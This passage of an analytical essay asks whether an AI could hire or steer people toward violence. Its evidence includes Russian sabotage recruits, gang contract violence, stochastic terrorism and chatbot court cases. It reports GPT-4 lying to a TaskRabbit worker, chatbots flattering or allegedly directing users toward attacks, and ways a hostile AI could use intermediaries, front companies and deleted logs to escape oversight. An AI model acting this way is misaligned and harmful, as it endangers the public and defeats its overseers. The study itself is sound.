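Successful hackers may also be more likely to hire others than to take orders. In October 2025, Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters offered $10 in bitcoin to anyone who would pester executives at companies it was extorting. Even someone young and inexperienced can run a criminal business. Eurojust's *Teenagers suspected of leading ransomware group arrested during international operation* reports that investigators identified a 16-year-old as the main operator of KillSec, a ransomware group responsible for almost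 1,000 attacks. A teenager who can run his own extortion business has less reason to work for a stranger, although he might do it for a large fee.

So Scattered Spider's record gives little reason to think that the Com's best hackers are for hire. Members of the Com's offline branch do sell attacks at posted prices, but evidence on those sales is limited. Much better evidence about anonymous clients comes from people who had no connection to the Com.

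### Russia's "disposable" agents

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, its intelligence services have paid people across Europe to set fires, vandalize property and photograph infrastructure. Researchers often call these people disposable agents. Most have no formal tie to Russia.

The largest published account comes from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and the think tank GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and describes 172 perpetrators. About 95 percent were ordinary citizens with no formal ties to Russian intelligence. Money was the main motive. Only 26 of the 172 were clearly pro-Kremlin, and most of those still took payment.

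The payments were often small. People who traveled to another country for an attack mostly received a few hundred euros. Charter 97 (2026), a Belarusian news site, reports payments from a few dollars for graffiti to $10,000 for more serious crimes, and says several saboteurs got nothing. Dylan Earl, a 21-year-old Briton whose group burned a London warehouse holding equipment for Ukraine, was to receive £9,000. According to The Moscow Times (2026), his handlers reportedly reduced the payment because he had not waited for their final confirmation.

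A client who doesn't pay will have trouble using the same person again, which matters little if he only wants one arson attack. But Schuurman (2026), in *Russia's low-level agents*, analyzed 145 of these recruits and found that more than a third took part in several operations and over a quarter worked in several countries. ICCT describes recruits whose tasks and fees grew over time.

The Moscow Times' *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works* (2026) goes further and objects to the word "disposable" altogether. It argues that the term draws attention to the people police have caught and away from unidentified agents who are moving on to harder tasks. This would be hard to prove from arrest data, but the objection is reasonable, because the agents who are best at the work are presumably underrepresented in every dataset.

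### Who knew whom they were working for?

Some recruits worked for a client they approved of rather than for anyone who would pay. All but one of the 26 pro-Kremlin perpetrators knew they were acting for Russian intelligence, and ICCT says Earl's group had approached the Russians itself.

Younger recruits often didn't know who the true client was. ICCT found that recruiters lured them under false pretenses through apps such as TikTok and Telegram, and reportedly presented some tasks as challenges in a game. The recruits wanted quick money, and many were vulnerable, including refugees from Ukraine who had arrived without their parents and had no stable income.

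They were also a minority. Of the 172, 11 were under 18 and another 14 were between 18 and 21. The agents in Schuurman's dataset were typically in their mid-thirties. Both datasets are therefore evidence against the common view of sabotage as a crime of bored teenagers, at least in the countries they cover.

The picture fits Ukraine better. Moldova Suverană's *ADOLESCENȚI UCRAINENI RECRUTAȚI DE SPIONII RUȘI PRIN TELEGRAM ȘI JOCURI ONLINE* reports that Ukraine's security service counted 365 teenagers among the people Russia recruited for sabotage there between 2024 and 2026. They made up 26.4 percent of the total, which implies about 1,380 recruits. According to the service, recruiters look for teenagers who need money or a sense of belonging, and tell them that their age protects them from prosecution. The boy in Hässelby said Chai had told him much the same. The claim was false in Ukraine,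 where people can be criminally liable for some serious offenses from the age of 14.

Russia accuses Ukraine of using the same approach. Ivanov, in *В 17 регионах РФ суровые сроки получили 39 молодых уродов-диверсантов*, reprints a press release from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, about 39 convicted saboteurs born between 1995 and 2010. The FSB says Ukrainian handlers found them in Telegram groups for people seeking fast earnings, then blocked them or paid much less than promised. Their sentences ranged from 10 to 26 years. Both governments' numbers deserve less trust than the European ones, because both are at war and have a reason to describe saboteurs as the enemy's paid dupes, particularly if some acted out of conviction.

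### A false client for people who already hate

In two of ICCT's cases, recruiters approached extremists and lied to them about what the attack was for. This makes the cases especially relevant to premise 2, that a stranger can steer people who want destruction.

In one case, a hired agent failed to set fire to a house. His Russian handlers then posted a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of color lived in the house. ICCT doesn't say whether anyone accepted. Anyone who did would have thought he was attacking his own enemy, while serving a government he might never have considered.

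The other case involved a Russian-backed network of Telegram channels that emerged after the 2024 riots in Britain. Its operators posed as right-wing extremists and offered £2,500 for burning a police vehicle and £100 for videos of vandalism against mosques. ICCT links the network to Islamophobic graffiti on several Islamic sites in London in January 2025.

Someone who painted a mosque for £100 may have wanted to do it anyway. If so, the offer affected only when he acted and perhaps which building he chose. A client may need no more than that, and it requires no long relationship. The channels were a disguise, and an AI could copy them because they consisted of posts, prices and payments.

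These two cases are a small part of the evidence. ICCT found links to far-right extremism in only ten of the 172 perpetrators, and its dataset has no category for people who want destruction without a cause. The dataset shows that anonymous clients can find people to commit violence, but almost all of those people wanted money. The bounties suggest that people motivated by hatred can be hired for less, so extremists and nihilists could appeal to a client with little to spend, though nobody seems to have tested this.

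### How often hiring works

The German broadcaster DW reports on an earlier study of 110 acts of sabotage and attempted attacks up to July 2025. The perpetrators carried out 89 of them and the authorities foiled 21, a success rate of 81 percent. The true rate is probably lower, because intelligence services don't always disclose the plots they disrupt.

The other rate is the share of people who act after a recruiter contacts them, and it seems to be tiny. *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*, by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, quotes a man who calls mass recruitment on social media "trash fishing" because so few attempts work. He adds that the costs are minimal too. OCCRP notes that many recruitment attempts probably never become public.

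An AI could do this kind of recruiting much faster than a person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 500 people who answer a vague job offer will eventually set a fire, and that a recruiter spends half an hour talking to each of them. Finding one arsonist would take 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. An equally convincing AI could hold all 500 conversations in an afternoon. But 499 other people would have received a strange offer and could report it.

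Anonymity is also imperfect. Schuurman found that Russian networks are hierarchical and compartmentalized, apparently so that Moscow can deny involvement, but that intelligence officers' careless security undermines the denials. An AI wouldn't necessarily be more careful. But investigators often can't identify even the person who did the work. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and they rarely identify the perpetrators.

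### Teenagers hired to kill

Criminal gangs in Europe use a similar system for shootings and bombings, with younger recruits. Europol, the European Union's police agency, calls it "violence as a service", and Catherine De Bolle, Europol's head until recently, described it to ABC News as "a cheap build-your-own contract killer scheme". The gangs look for recruits as young as 13 on gaming sites and messaging apps, according to ABC News' *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* (2026).

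Europol formed a task force called Grimm in 2025. By June 2026 it had made nearly 300 arrests in 11 countries and identified more than 1,500 people linked to these crimes, most of them suspects and their associates. So at most about a fifth of those identified had been arrested. The figures don't separate the teenagers who carried out attacks from the people who recruited them.

They also don't show how often the attacks went as planned. In March 2025 a teenage recruit in Stockholm shot and killed Rio, a 16-year-old who was walking home from the gym with friends. Detectives told his mother he had been in the wrong place at the wrong time. A gang that wants to frighten a neighborhood may tolerate mistakes like this, but a client who needed a particular person dead would not.

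The work is also less remote than the word "online" suggests. The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* (2026) describes five alleged organizers and recruiters, aged 21 to 31, whom police arrested that August and September. One, a 21-year-old Swede, allegedly trained young recruits to kill and supplied their weapons. A recruiter that existed only as text would need someone else to do this part. But police couldn't arrest such a recruiter as they did these five men, who were caught even though they lived abroad.

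A teenager may know only the account that offered him the job, and the gang behind the account may be working for someone else. ICCT suggests, as a hypothesis, that Russia may have subcontracted some Scandinavian operations to Iran, which has used the Swedish gang Foxtrot. If so, a boy hired by the gang in Stockholm could have been working for Russia. An AI that hired through such a chain would not have to deceive the boy, because the intermediaries would already have hidden the client from him. But it would have to deceive or pay the gang, whose leaders are likely to be warier than he is.

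### Has an AI hired anyone?

AI systems have found people to do small tasks, but the documented cases are harmless and involved a lot of human help. In the best-known case, from 2023, a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center tested whether OpenAI's unreleased model GPT-4 could gather resources by itself. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs, and sought help from a worker on TaskRabbit, an online market for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

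A researcher operated the website for GPT-4, so the model acted less independently than retellings often imply, though current models can use a browser themselves. The case does show that a suspicious worker asked the right question and accepted a simple lie. But the stakes were low and the worker thought they were doing a kindness for someone with poor eyesight, whereas a person asked to burn down a warehouse would likely ask harder questions.

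RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents offer people money for physical errands. A *Wired* reporter who signed up that month earned nothing and found that the jobs were mostly publicity for AI startups. If a company's staff decide what an agent should ask for, the agent is only passing on their instructions.

No public case involves an AI that hired someone for a crime on its own initiative. But the sabotage cases suggest that an AI could find people willing to do the work, since hundreds have already committed crimes for clients they knew only as an account. It remains uncertain whether an AI with no human behind it could choose a useful act, find the money, judge which recruits were serious and check that they had done the work. Human handlers have trouble with several of these tasks.

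### When the AI does the hacking itself

A hostile AI might have no use for Scattered Spider if it could break into companies alone. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. According to the institute, the network, called Zero Energy, has stronger security than its earlier one and no deliberately planted way in.

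*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours and cost $429. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Earl's promised fee for burning one warehouse would have paid for about 70 of GPT-6.2 Astra's intrusions.

The test was easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Being noticed could matter a great deal. In tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 52 percent of challenges about evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6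 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. GPT-6.2 Astra is newer and may do better.

Scattered Spider also got into companies mainly by deceiving their employees, which is a different skill from finding weaknesses in a network. The institute's result therefore shows that the technical part is becoming very cheap, but not that an AI could do everything the crew did. A hostile AI that could already do the technical part would gain little from hiring teenage hackers for it, and would risk one of them giving an interview.

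### What would still need a person

Some tasks would still require people. Someone has to be physically present to set a fire, carry a package or connect a machine inside a locked building. Someone with a legal identity has to sign a lease or register a company. Anyone who holds the right digital key can spend cryptocurrency without a bank, but turning large amounts into ordinary money usually requires an account in a real person's name.

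Violence is the service that members of the Com are best placed to supply, and some already sell it. But gangs can offer recruits with training and weapons, and Russia's intelligence services found unemployed adults, petty criminals and refugees who were willing to commit arson. An AI would have no particular reason to choose someone who hates society over someone who is in debt.

Com members are less suited to supplying an identity. Many are minors, who generally can't sign a binding lease or run a company in their own names. Hackers in the Com have experience with stolen accounts and identities, but an AI that could break into a company might be able to steal them itself. A stolen identity also tends to fail once its owner notices or someone asks to meet in person.

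Bank accounts fall in between. People in the Com know how to move stolen cryptocurrency, and some would presumably let a stranger use an account for a share of the money. But banks look for sudden large payments to young customers with no income, and police are already interested in many of these people. An adult with a clean record who answered an ordinary job advertisement could open an account, rent an office and receive deliveries for months without doing anything he thought was wrong. The AI could give him a company name and a false purpose that he had no reason to doubt, so he wouldn't need to be willing to work for an unknown client.

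## Stochastic terrorism and what it can explain

"Stochastic terrorism" is the idea that someone who vilifies an enemy before a large enough audience will probably lead one listener to attack, though nobody can predict who or when. Statisticians call a process stochastic when its outcome depends partly on chance. The speaker doesn't have to hire, threaten or even know the attacker. An AI system may talk to many millions of people, so the idea might describe how one could cause violence without directing anybody.

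Even if it does, it supports a weaker claim than premise 2, which is that a stranger can steer people who want destruction. A speaker who only raises the odds of an attack hasn't chosen the act. Speech comes closer to steering when the speaker keeps naming the same target.

### From insurance to a blog post

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers needed a way to price terrorism risk. The risk analyst Gordon Woo compared the problem to assessing earthquake risk in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* (2002). Nobody can predict the next large earthquake in California, but analysts can estimate how likely a set of buildings is to suffer losses in a given year. One of the paper's headings is "A stochastic terrorism model", where "stochastic" describes the model, not the terrorism.

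*Stochastic terrorism* (Angove, 2024) reports that writers usually trace the concept to Woo's paper. *Van woorden naar daden* (Nederveen, Zürcher and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Dutch government, calls this a mistake, and the original supports that view. Woo mentions that public exhortations on radio, television and the internet might draw in people with no earlier ties to terrorists, but he calls this "swarming".

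The current meaning of "stochastic terrorism" comes from an anonymous blogger called G2Geek, writing on the left-leaning site Daily Kos in 2011. G2Geek defined it as the use of mass communications to stir up random "lone wolves" to commit violence that is "statistically predictable but individually unpredictable", and regarded the speaker as the terrorist and the attacker as only a "missile". Others soon applied the idea to the January 2011 shooting in Tucson, Arizona, as in Eville Times' *Stochastic Terrorism* (2011).

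The blogger's main example was Byron Williams, who shot and wounded two California Highway Patrol officers in 2010 while on his way to kill people at the Tides Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union in San Francisco. G2Geek (2014), in *Stochastic Terrorism G2Geek replies*, notes that the television host Glenn Beck had attacked Tides 29 times on his program, and that Williams called Beck his "schoolteacher". By then the blogger wanted to add "deliberate or reckless" to the definition, so it would cover only speakers who meant to cause violence or ignored the risk.

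Academics adopted the idea but changed it in different ways. Hamm and Spaaij's *The Age of Lone Wolf Terrorism* (2017) kept most of the blogger's definition but added that the violence must have an ideological motive. Nederveen and colleagues report that Hamm and Spaaij compare the speaker to an unskilled archer who shoots so many arrows that one eventually hits the bull's eye. Hamm and Spaaij also include the Islamic State's propaganda, which openly calls for violence, while other writers reserve the term for speakers who don't openly call for it. Popula's *four notes on stochastic terrorism* (2019) describes another change, in which some people dropped the emphasis on mass media and used the term for public demonization in general.

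Amman and Meloy (2024), in *Stochastic Terrorism and the Authoritarian Mindset*, don't require the speaker to intend violence. The speaker may hope for it or may be naive about the consequences. Their opening example is Henry II of England, whose angry speech about Thomas Becket preceded the archbishop's murder by four knights in 1170. It isn't a very good example, because the king was addressing his own household, and anyone there could have guessed who might act.

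### Four conditions

The definitions share a core that we can state as four conditions:

- Someone makes a public statement, usually one that demonizes a person or group.
- A large audience receives it.
- It raises the chance that someone in the audience will attack.
- The speaker doesn't choose the attacker.

Incitement is a legal category with different conditions from stochastic terrorism. Under the US Supreme Court's 1969 ruling in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, speech loses its constitutional protection if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed, even if nobody acts on it. Stochastic terrorism, as Amman and Meloy define it, requires an act of violence, possibly months later, but the speaker doesn't have to intend it. They stress that the term has no legal meaning.

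In direct recruitment, the recruiter deals with a particular person. For example, Chai, the Swedish teenager convicted over the Hässelby stabbings, was in contact with the boy who carried them out. The Terrorgram Collective's publications fit the four conditions better because anyone could read them and decide to act, though the group's leaders also dealt with some attackers personally.

Contagion, in which one attack inspires another, requires no speaker other than the attackers. In 2019 a gunman in Halle, Germany, failed to break into a synagogue and killed two people nearby. According to Angove, he was inspired by the man who had murdered 51 people in Christchurch, New Zealand, earlier that year. Some writers treat contagion as part of stochastic terrorism. Small Wars Journal's *The Buffalo Shooter, Stochastic Terrorism, and How to Counter It* describes a loop in which attacks produce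 news coverage and debate, which inspire more attacks. The two are worth distinguishing because silencing a demagogue would do little to stop killers from copying one another.

### A worked example

Suppose a million people hear a hostile message, and without it they would commit an average of one attack a year. If the message raises the rate by 50 percent, the average becomes 1.5 attacks a year. If attacks happen independently, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−rate), where e is about 2.718. The message therefore raises that chance from about 63 percent to about 78 percent.

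So an attack would probably have happened anyway, and even with the message there is a 22 percent chance of a year with no attacks. Over the long run the message causes one attack in three (0.5 out of 1.5), but we can't tell which ones. All the attackers heard it, and those who would have attacked regardless might quote it too.

A researcher who only counted attacks would need about 30 years of data for an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. In ten years she should expect 15 attacks instead of 10, but even if the message had no effect, chance alone would produce 15 or more in about 8 percent of ten-year periods. The 30-year figure assumes that she already knows the usual rate exactly. If she had to estimate it from earlier records, she would need about 60 years of data from before the message and another 60 from after it.

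Larger effects are much easier to detect. If the message tripled the rate, and she knew the usual rate, about three years would be enough. Changes in common outcomes are also easier to detect. A 50 percent rise from 100 threats a year would stand out within a year, so research on threats is more promising than research on killings.

Real attacks don't happen independently, which makes the counts harder to interpret. Woo argues that after a major attack the authorities tighten security, and terrorists wait for them to relax it. In his simplest model, successful attacks occur at rate U while security is relaxed, each attack starts a strict period, and security relaxes again at rate V. The long-run frequency of attacks is UV/(U+V). If U and V are both one a year, there is a major attack every two years on average. A message that raised U by 50 percent would raise this frequency only from 0.5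 to 0.6 a year, or by 20 percent, which would be even harder to detect. Contagion instead clusters attacks, and a researcher could easily mistake a cluster for the effect of a speech.

### Why single cases prove so little

Researchers can't observe what an attacker would have done if he had never heard the message. Nederveen and colleagues studied the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021, threats against the Dutch politician Sigrid Kaag, and the Halle attack, and couldn't establish causation in any of them. In each case, several influential people had spread overlapping ideas, and social media users had altered them while passing them on. The Halle attacker's antisemitism was far more extreme than the rhetoric of the German politician whose influence the researchers considered, and nobody knows whether the attacker admired that politician.

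Attackers' statements about their own motives don't settle the matter. Amman and Meloy quote a Capitol defendant, Garrett Miller, who said he believed he was following Donald Trump's instructions. He may have been telling the truth, but as Nederveen and colleagues point out, defendants can make such statements to appear less guilty.

Another difficulty is that researchers usually begin with an attack and look backward for a speech. Under Amman and Meloy's definition, the process isn't complete until there is violence. Nederveen and colleagues don't think violence is strictly necessary, but they too picked cases in which violence or threats had followed. This leaves out the hostile speeches after which nothing happened, so we can't tell whether attacks are more common after such speeches than at other times. Nederveen and colleagues note that most dehumanizing language doesn't lead to violence,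 even when it explicitly calls for it.

One study that Amman and Meloy cite has a better design, because it compared the emotional content of speeches before violent events with that of speeches before nonviolent ones. But a difference wouldn't show that the speeches caused the violence, because speakers may sound angrier when a conflict is already getting worse.

Some writers infer a speaker's intent from the result. G2Geek points out that another of Beck's fans, Richard Poplawski, had killed three Pittsburgh police officers in 2009, the year before Williams's attempt. The blogger concludes, "Once is a tragedy, twice is enemy action." But two attacks don't show intent. In the worked example, there would be two or more attacks in about 26 percent of years even if the message had no effect. A host with millions of viewers will have some violent ones whatever he talks about. Beck could fairly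 be called reckless if he knew that his words raised the risk, but whether they did is disputed.

The theory is also almost impossible to refute with a single case. Believers count an attack as confirmation, but when nobody attacks, they can reply that an attack was only likely. Angove quotes another scholar, Kurt Braddock, who calls an eventual attack "a near certainty". Because that prediction has no deadline, it can't be proved wrong, however long nobody attacks.

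Nederveen and colleagues compare the problem to weather forecasting. A forecast of a 25 percent chance of rain isn't wrong if the day stays dry, because forecasters know from past records how often it rains in such conditions. Nobody has comparable records for speech, and the researchers doubt anyone could compile them. They advise dropping the term, partly because "stochastic" suggests a calculation that nobody has done. They also object that "terrorism" is too serious a label for speech that may be lawful.

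### What defenders can reply

We may have good reason to think a message caused some attacks even if we can't identify which ones. Doctors usually can't say whether smoking caused a particular patient's lung cancer, but they know from comparing large groups that it causes many cases. The idea of stochastic terrorism can be tested similarly if we treat it as a claim about attack rates.

The comparison requires groups that differ in what they heard but are otherwise alike. Nederveen and colleagues think that even natural experiments, in which chance or geography creates such groups, are impossible here. That seems too strong. If hills blocked a radio station's signal in some villages but not in others nearby, researchers could compare the violence in the two sets. Such a study could show that the broadcasts had caused some attacks, though not which ones.

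Speech may explain whom people attack better than why they attack at all. Williams might have become violent without Beck, but he would probably not have driven toward the Tides Foundation, which few television viewers had any reason to think about. Someone who wants destruction but has no cause has no particular enemy for a speaker to demonize, and Hamm and Spaaij's definition excludes violence without an ideological motive. But he might still pick a target from whatever he has heard about most.

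The same reasoning can also implicate speakers who tell the truth. In 2012 Floyd Corkins tried to commit a mass killing at the Family Research Council, a conservative organization in the United States. He chose it because the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, had listed it among anti-gay groups. Hamm and Spaaij include this as a case study of stochastic terrorism. Angove objects that anyone who accurately described an organization as hateful could then count as a terrorist. He would limit the concept to false or misleading demonization.

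Angove's condition makes sense for deciding whom to blame, but it doesn't help establish causes, because a true accusation might provoke an attack just as easily as a false one. He accepts that his version would be hard to use in empirical research. He prefers the phrase "stochastic violence" and values the idea mainly because it draws attention to the mainstream politicians and media that spread the same hostility as the demagogue.

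### A system that talks to everyone in private

A chatbot may have a larger audience than any broadcaster, and its developers may not know which user will turn violent. But there is no public message, because each user sees different words in a conversation that nobody else can criticize or pass on. Nederveen and colleagues describe a process in which people on social media repeat a hostile statement and make it more extreme before anyone acts on it. In a private chat nobody else can do this, though the chatbot and the user might do it between themselves.

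Courts may treat private messages differently as well. The same researchers describe a Dutch case in which a minor offered €200 on Snapchat to people who would beat up a man. An appeals court acquitted him of incitement because the message had reached too few people to count as public. A chatbot could tell a million users the same thing in separate conversations, each reaching only one person.

The fourth condition, that the speaker doesn't choose the attacker, may fail too. A television host can't see which viewer is becoming dangerous, but people tell chatbots a lot about themselves. If a system encouraged everyone slightly, the comparison with stochastic terrorism would hold fairly well, and the system would have little control over what happened. If it identified the angriest users and encouraged them more strongly, it would be selecting its attackers, and we should call that recruitment.

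Although the analogy is weaker, the evidence could be much better, because a company that keeps complete logs knows what its chatbot told each user and when. A log can show whether the user or the chatbot first mentioned violence. Together with police evidence, it could supply the before-and-after record that researchers need to show that the chatbot steered the user. In 2014, G2Geek imagined a similar case in which investigators linked 30 murders by tracing the 300 people who had opened a particular video. One viewer in ten had killed someone, which would make the connection obvious without statistics, but real effects would surely be far smaller.

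The large audience that makes a hostile chatbot dangerous would also let the company measure a small effect by comparing users. Suppose the company gives two versions of its chatbot to randomly chosen halves of its users, and later discovers that one version was more hostile. If the usual rate is again one attack per million people a year, and the hostile version raises it by 50 percent, about 60 million users in each half would be enough to detect the rise in one year. The researcher in the worked example would need 120 years to collect the same amount of data.

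The company would have to match its accounts with police records, and many accounts don't carry a real name. The company also might not want to know the answer. Investigators who read only the attackers' logs would repeat the mistake of starting from the violence. They would also need logs from users who had similar conversations and hurt nobody, which would mean reading the private conversations of many innocent people. Some models run on a user's own computer, where the developer keeps no log. A hostile AI that controlled its own records could delete or alter them, leaving investigators less to study than a television broadcast would leave.

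## Chatbots that gave their users direction

Several criminal investigations and lawsuits involve logs of what chatbots told their users, and some users have donated their logs to researchers. A chatbot can contribute to violence in three ways. It gives assistance when it helps with a plan the user already has, reinforcement when it strengthens a wish the user already has, and direction when it suggests the act itself. Only direction counts as steering, so it matters most to premise 3, that an AI can be the stranger who steers people who want destruction.

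One conversation can include all three roles. Most public descriptions of these conversations come from people suing, prosecuting or defending the company.

### Assistance: Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. A year later the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, after prosecutors initially reviewed messages between the chatbot and the accused, Phoenix Ikner. According to Jacksonville Today's *Attorney general investigates ChatGPT in FSU shooting* (2026), prosecutors want to establish whether ChatGPT aided, abetted or advised the commission of a crime. Uthmeier said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges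 for murder". This was his opinion at the start of the investigation, and no court has endorsed it.

Civil plaintiffs describe the chatbot's role in different ways. In a federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, a survivor of the FSU shooting claims that ChatGPT helped plan the attack, which would be assistance (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Another plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting, which would be reinforcement. OpenAI replies that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and was not obliged to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also asked the court to dismiss three suits, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT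 Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

ChatGPT did not propose the attack in any of these descriptions. Chaney (2026) reports in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* that Ikner's trial has moved to June 2027, so it will be some time before a court establishes what he did, let alone how much the chatbot contributed.

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier over content about violence, but did not tell the police. The company said it had considered telling them but had not seen a credible and imminent threat. The ban shows that OpenAI found the conversations alarming, but not that ChatGPT gave any useful help, so the case is only provisionally classed as assistance.

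### When should a company call the police?

According to Fortune (2026), Florida prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats to harm others, and its policies on reporting possible crimes. OpenAI denied responsibility for the Florida shooting and said it had shared information with law enforcement on its own initiative.

Reporting every alarming conversation would overwhelm the police. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a chatbot's 800 million users will attack someone this year, and that the company's software flags 90 percent of them along with 0.01 percent of everyone else. The software would flag 90 future attackers and about 80,000 other people. Police would have to look into about 890 people for each attacker, and most of the others would be novelists, gamers, frightened people and people in a bad mood.

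Human reviewers can shorten the list of flagged accounts, and an account that a company has closed over violence is a much stronger warning sign than an automatic flag. But closing an account makes the person harder to watch, because he can open another or switch to a different chatbot. OpenAI later told the Canadian government that, under its revised rules, it would refer an account like the Tumbler Ridge shooter's to the police.

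A report might still not have prevented the attack. British officials received three referrals about Axel Rudakubana and closed each one. If companies report more users, the people who receive those reports need to know what to do about someone with violent interests and no clear ideology.

### Reinforcement: Jaswant Singh Chail

The facts are best established in a British case, because it ended in a conviction and prosecutors read the messages in court. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a weapon, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. That month he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a chatbot companion he had created on the app Replika. Sarai replied that it was impressed when he told it he was an assassin, and it also called his plan wise.

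Chail pleaded guilty to charges including an offense under the Treason Act. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital.

The order of events suggests that the chatbot reinforced Chail's intentions rather than directing him. Before he began using Replika, he had applied for jobs that might bring him near the royal family. He said he wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British-commanded troops killed hundreds of Indians. He therefore had a cause and a target, and Sarai's replies expressed approval.

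We can't tell whether he would have gone to Windsor without that approval. He was psychotic at the time and might have found encouragement elsewhere. Still, the case shows how little a chatbot needs to do to reinforce a plan. Replika in 2021 was primitive by today's standards, but it came across as admiring because it agreed with whatever the user typed.

### Direction: Jonathan Gavalas

The clearest allegation that a chatbot gave its user direction comes from a lawsuit against Google. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on October 2, 2025. His father, Joel, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, on March 4, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. The details of the conversations that follow are Joel's allegations.

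The suit alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, convinced Gavalas that it was a conscious superintelligence, that they were in love, and that he had been chosen to lead a war to free it from captivity. Gemini also allegedly convinced him that he was under federal investigation and that his father was a "foreign intelligence asset" (ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt*).

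Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports that by late September he had allegedly begun to follow the commands of this AI "wife". On September 29 he went armed to a storage area near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck that was supposed to be carrying a humanoid robot. According to O'Brien (2026), his alleged mission was to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy all records and witnesses. No truck came, and nobody was hurt.

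Over the next few days the chatbot allegedly gave him more assignments, which he attempted, and then urged him to end his life. According to the suit, he voiced doubts several times and worried about the effect on his family.

Google says it designed Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that the chatbot refers users to crisis hotlines, according to Ground News' *Lawsuit alleges Google's Gemini guided man to consider 'mass casualty' event*. The complaint also claims that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in about two months and that no person reviewed the conversations. Google disputes this, according to BroBible's *Father Of Florida Man Sues Google, Blames Gemini AI Chatbot*. The case is in federal court in Northern California, and no court seems to have ruled on the claims yet.

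If the full logs match the complaint, this would be a case of a chatbot steering its user. Published summaries of the complaint mention no earlier plan by Gavalas to attack anything. In them, Gemini proposes a particular act at a particular place, and Gavalas goes there. But a complaint quotes the messages that help the plaintiff. The full logs could show that Gavalas introduced the robot himself, or first presented the whole thing as a story.

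The alleged mission served nobody's purpose, since the truck apparently did not exist and Gemini had nothing to gain from destroying one. A likely explanation is that the model was continuing a thriller about a captive AI while Gavalas took its replies as orders. This would still be direction, because the chatbot, not Gavalas, came up with the act. A hostile AI would also have to choose a real target that advanced its aims, and then keep a deluded man to the plan.

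The case also suggests that an AI may not have to pass itself off as human. Gavalas knew he was dealing with an AI, and if the complaint is right, that was why he went. He wasn't fully a knowing ally, because he was wrong about what the AI was and what its goals were. But he had apparently come to care more about a machine than about his own safety. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that he hated society or wanted it to collapse.

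### How a delusional spiral develops

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot confirm each other's false beliefs more and more strongly. Three ordinary features of chatbots help produce these spirals.

Chatbots flatter users partly because they are trained on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, rated conversations positively more often than average when those conversations risked distorting their beliefs or taking over their decisions.

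A chatbot's earlier flattery is hard to escape because the model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, including its own messages. Once it has generated a reply affirming that a user has made a great discovery, that reply is part of the text it continues. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats, so a new conversation was no longer a completely fresh start.

Role-play supplies a plot, because a story needs new events to keep going. A chatbot asked to play a conscious being can do so convincingly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who began by generating fiction and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

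Together, these features can turn a passing thought into a settled belief. For example, a lonely man asks whether the chatbot is alive. It praises the question and plays along, and he gives it a name. The next day it remembers the name and greets him as the one person who understood. When his sister objects, the chatbot can explain her doubts as part of the story. He then talks to her less, which leaves fewer people to contradict it.

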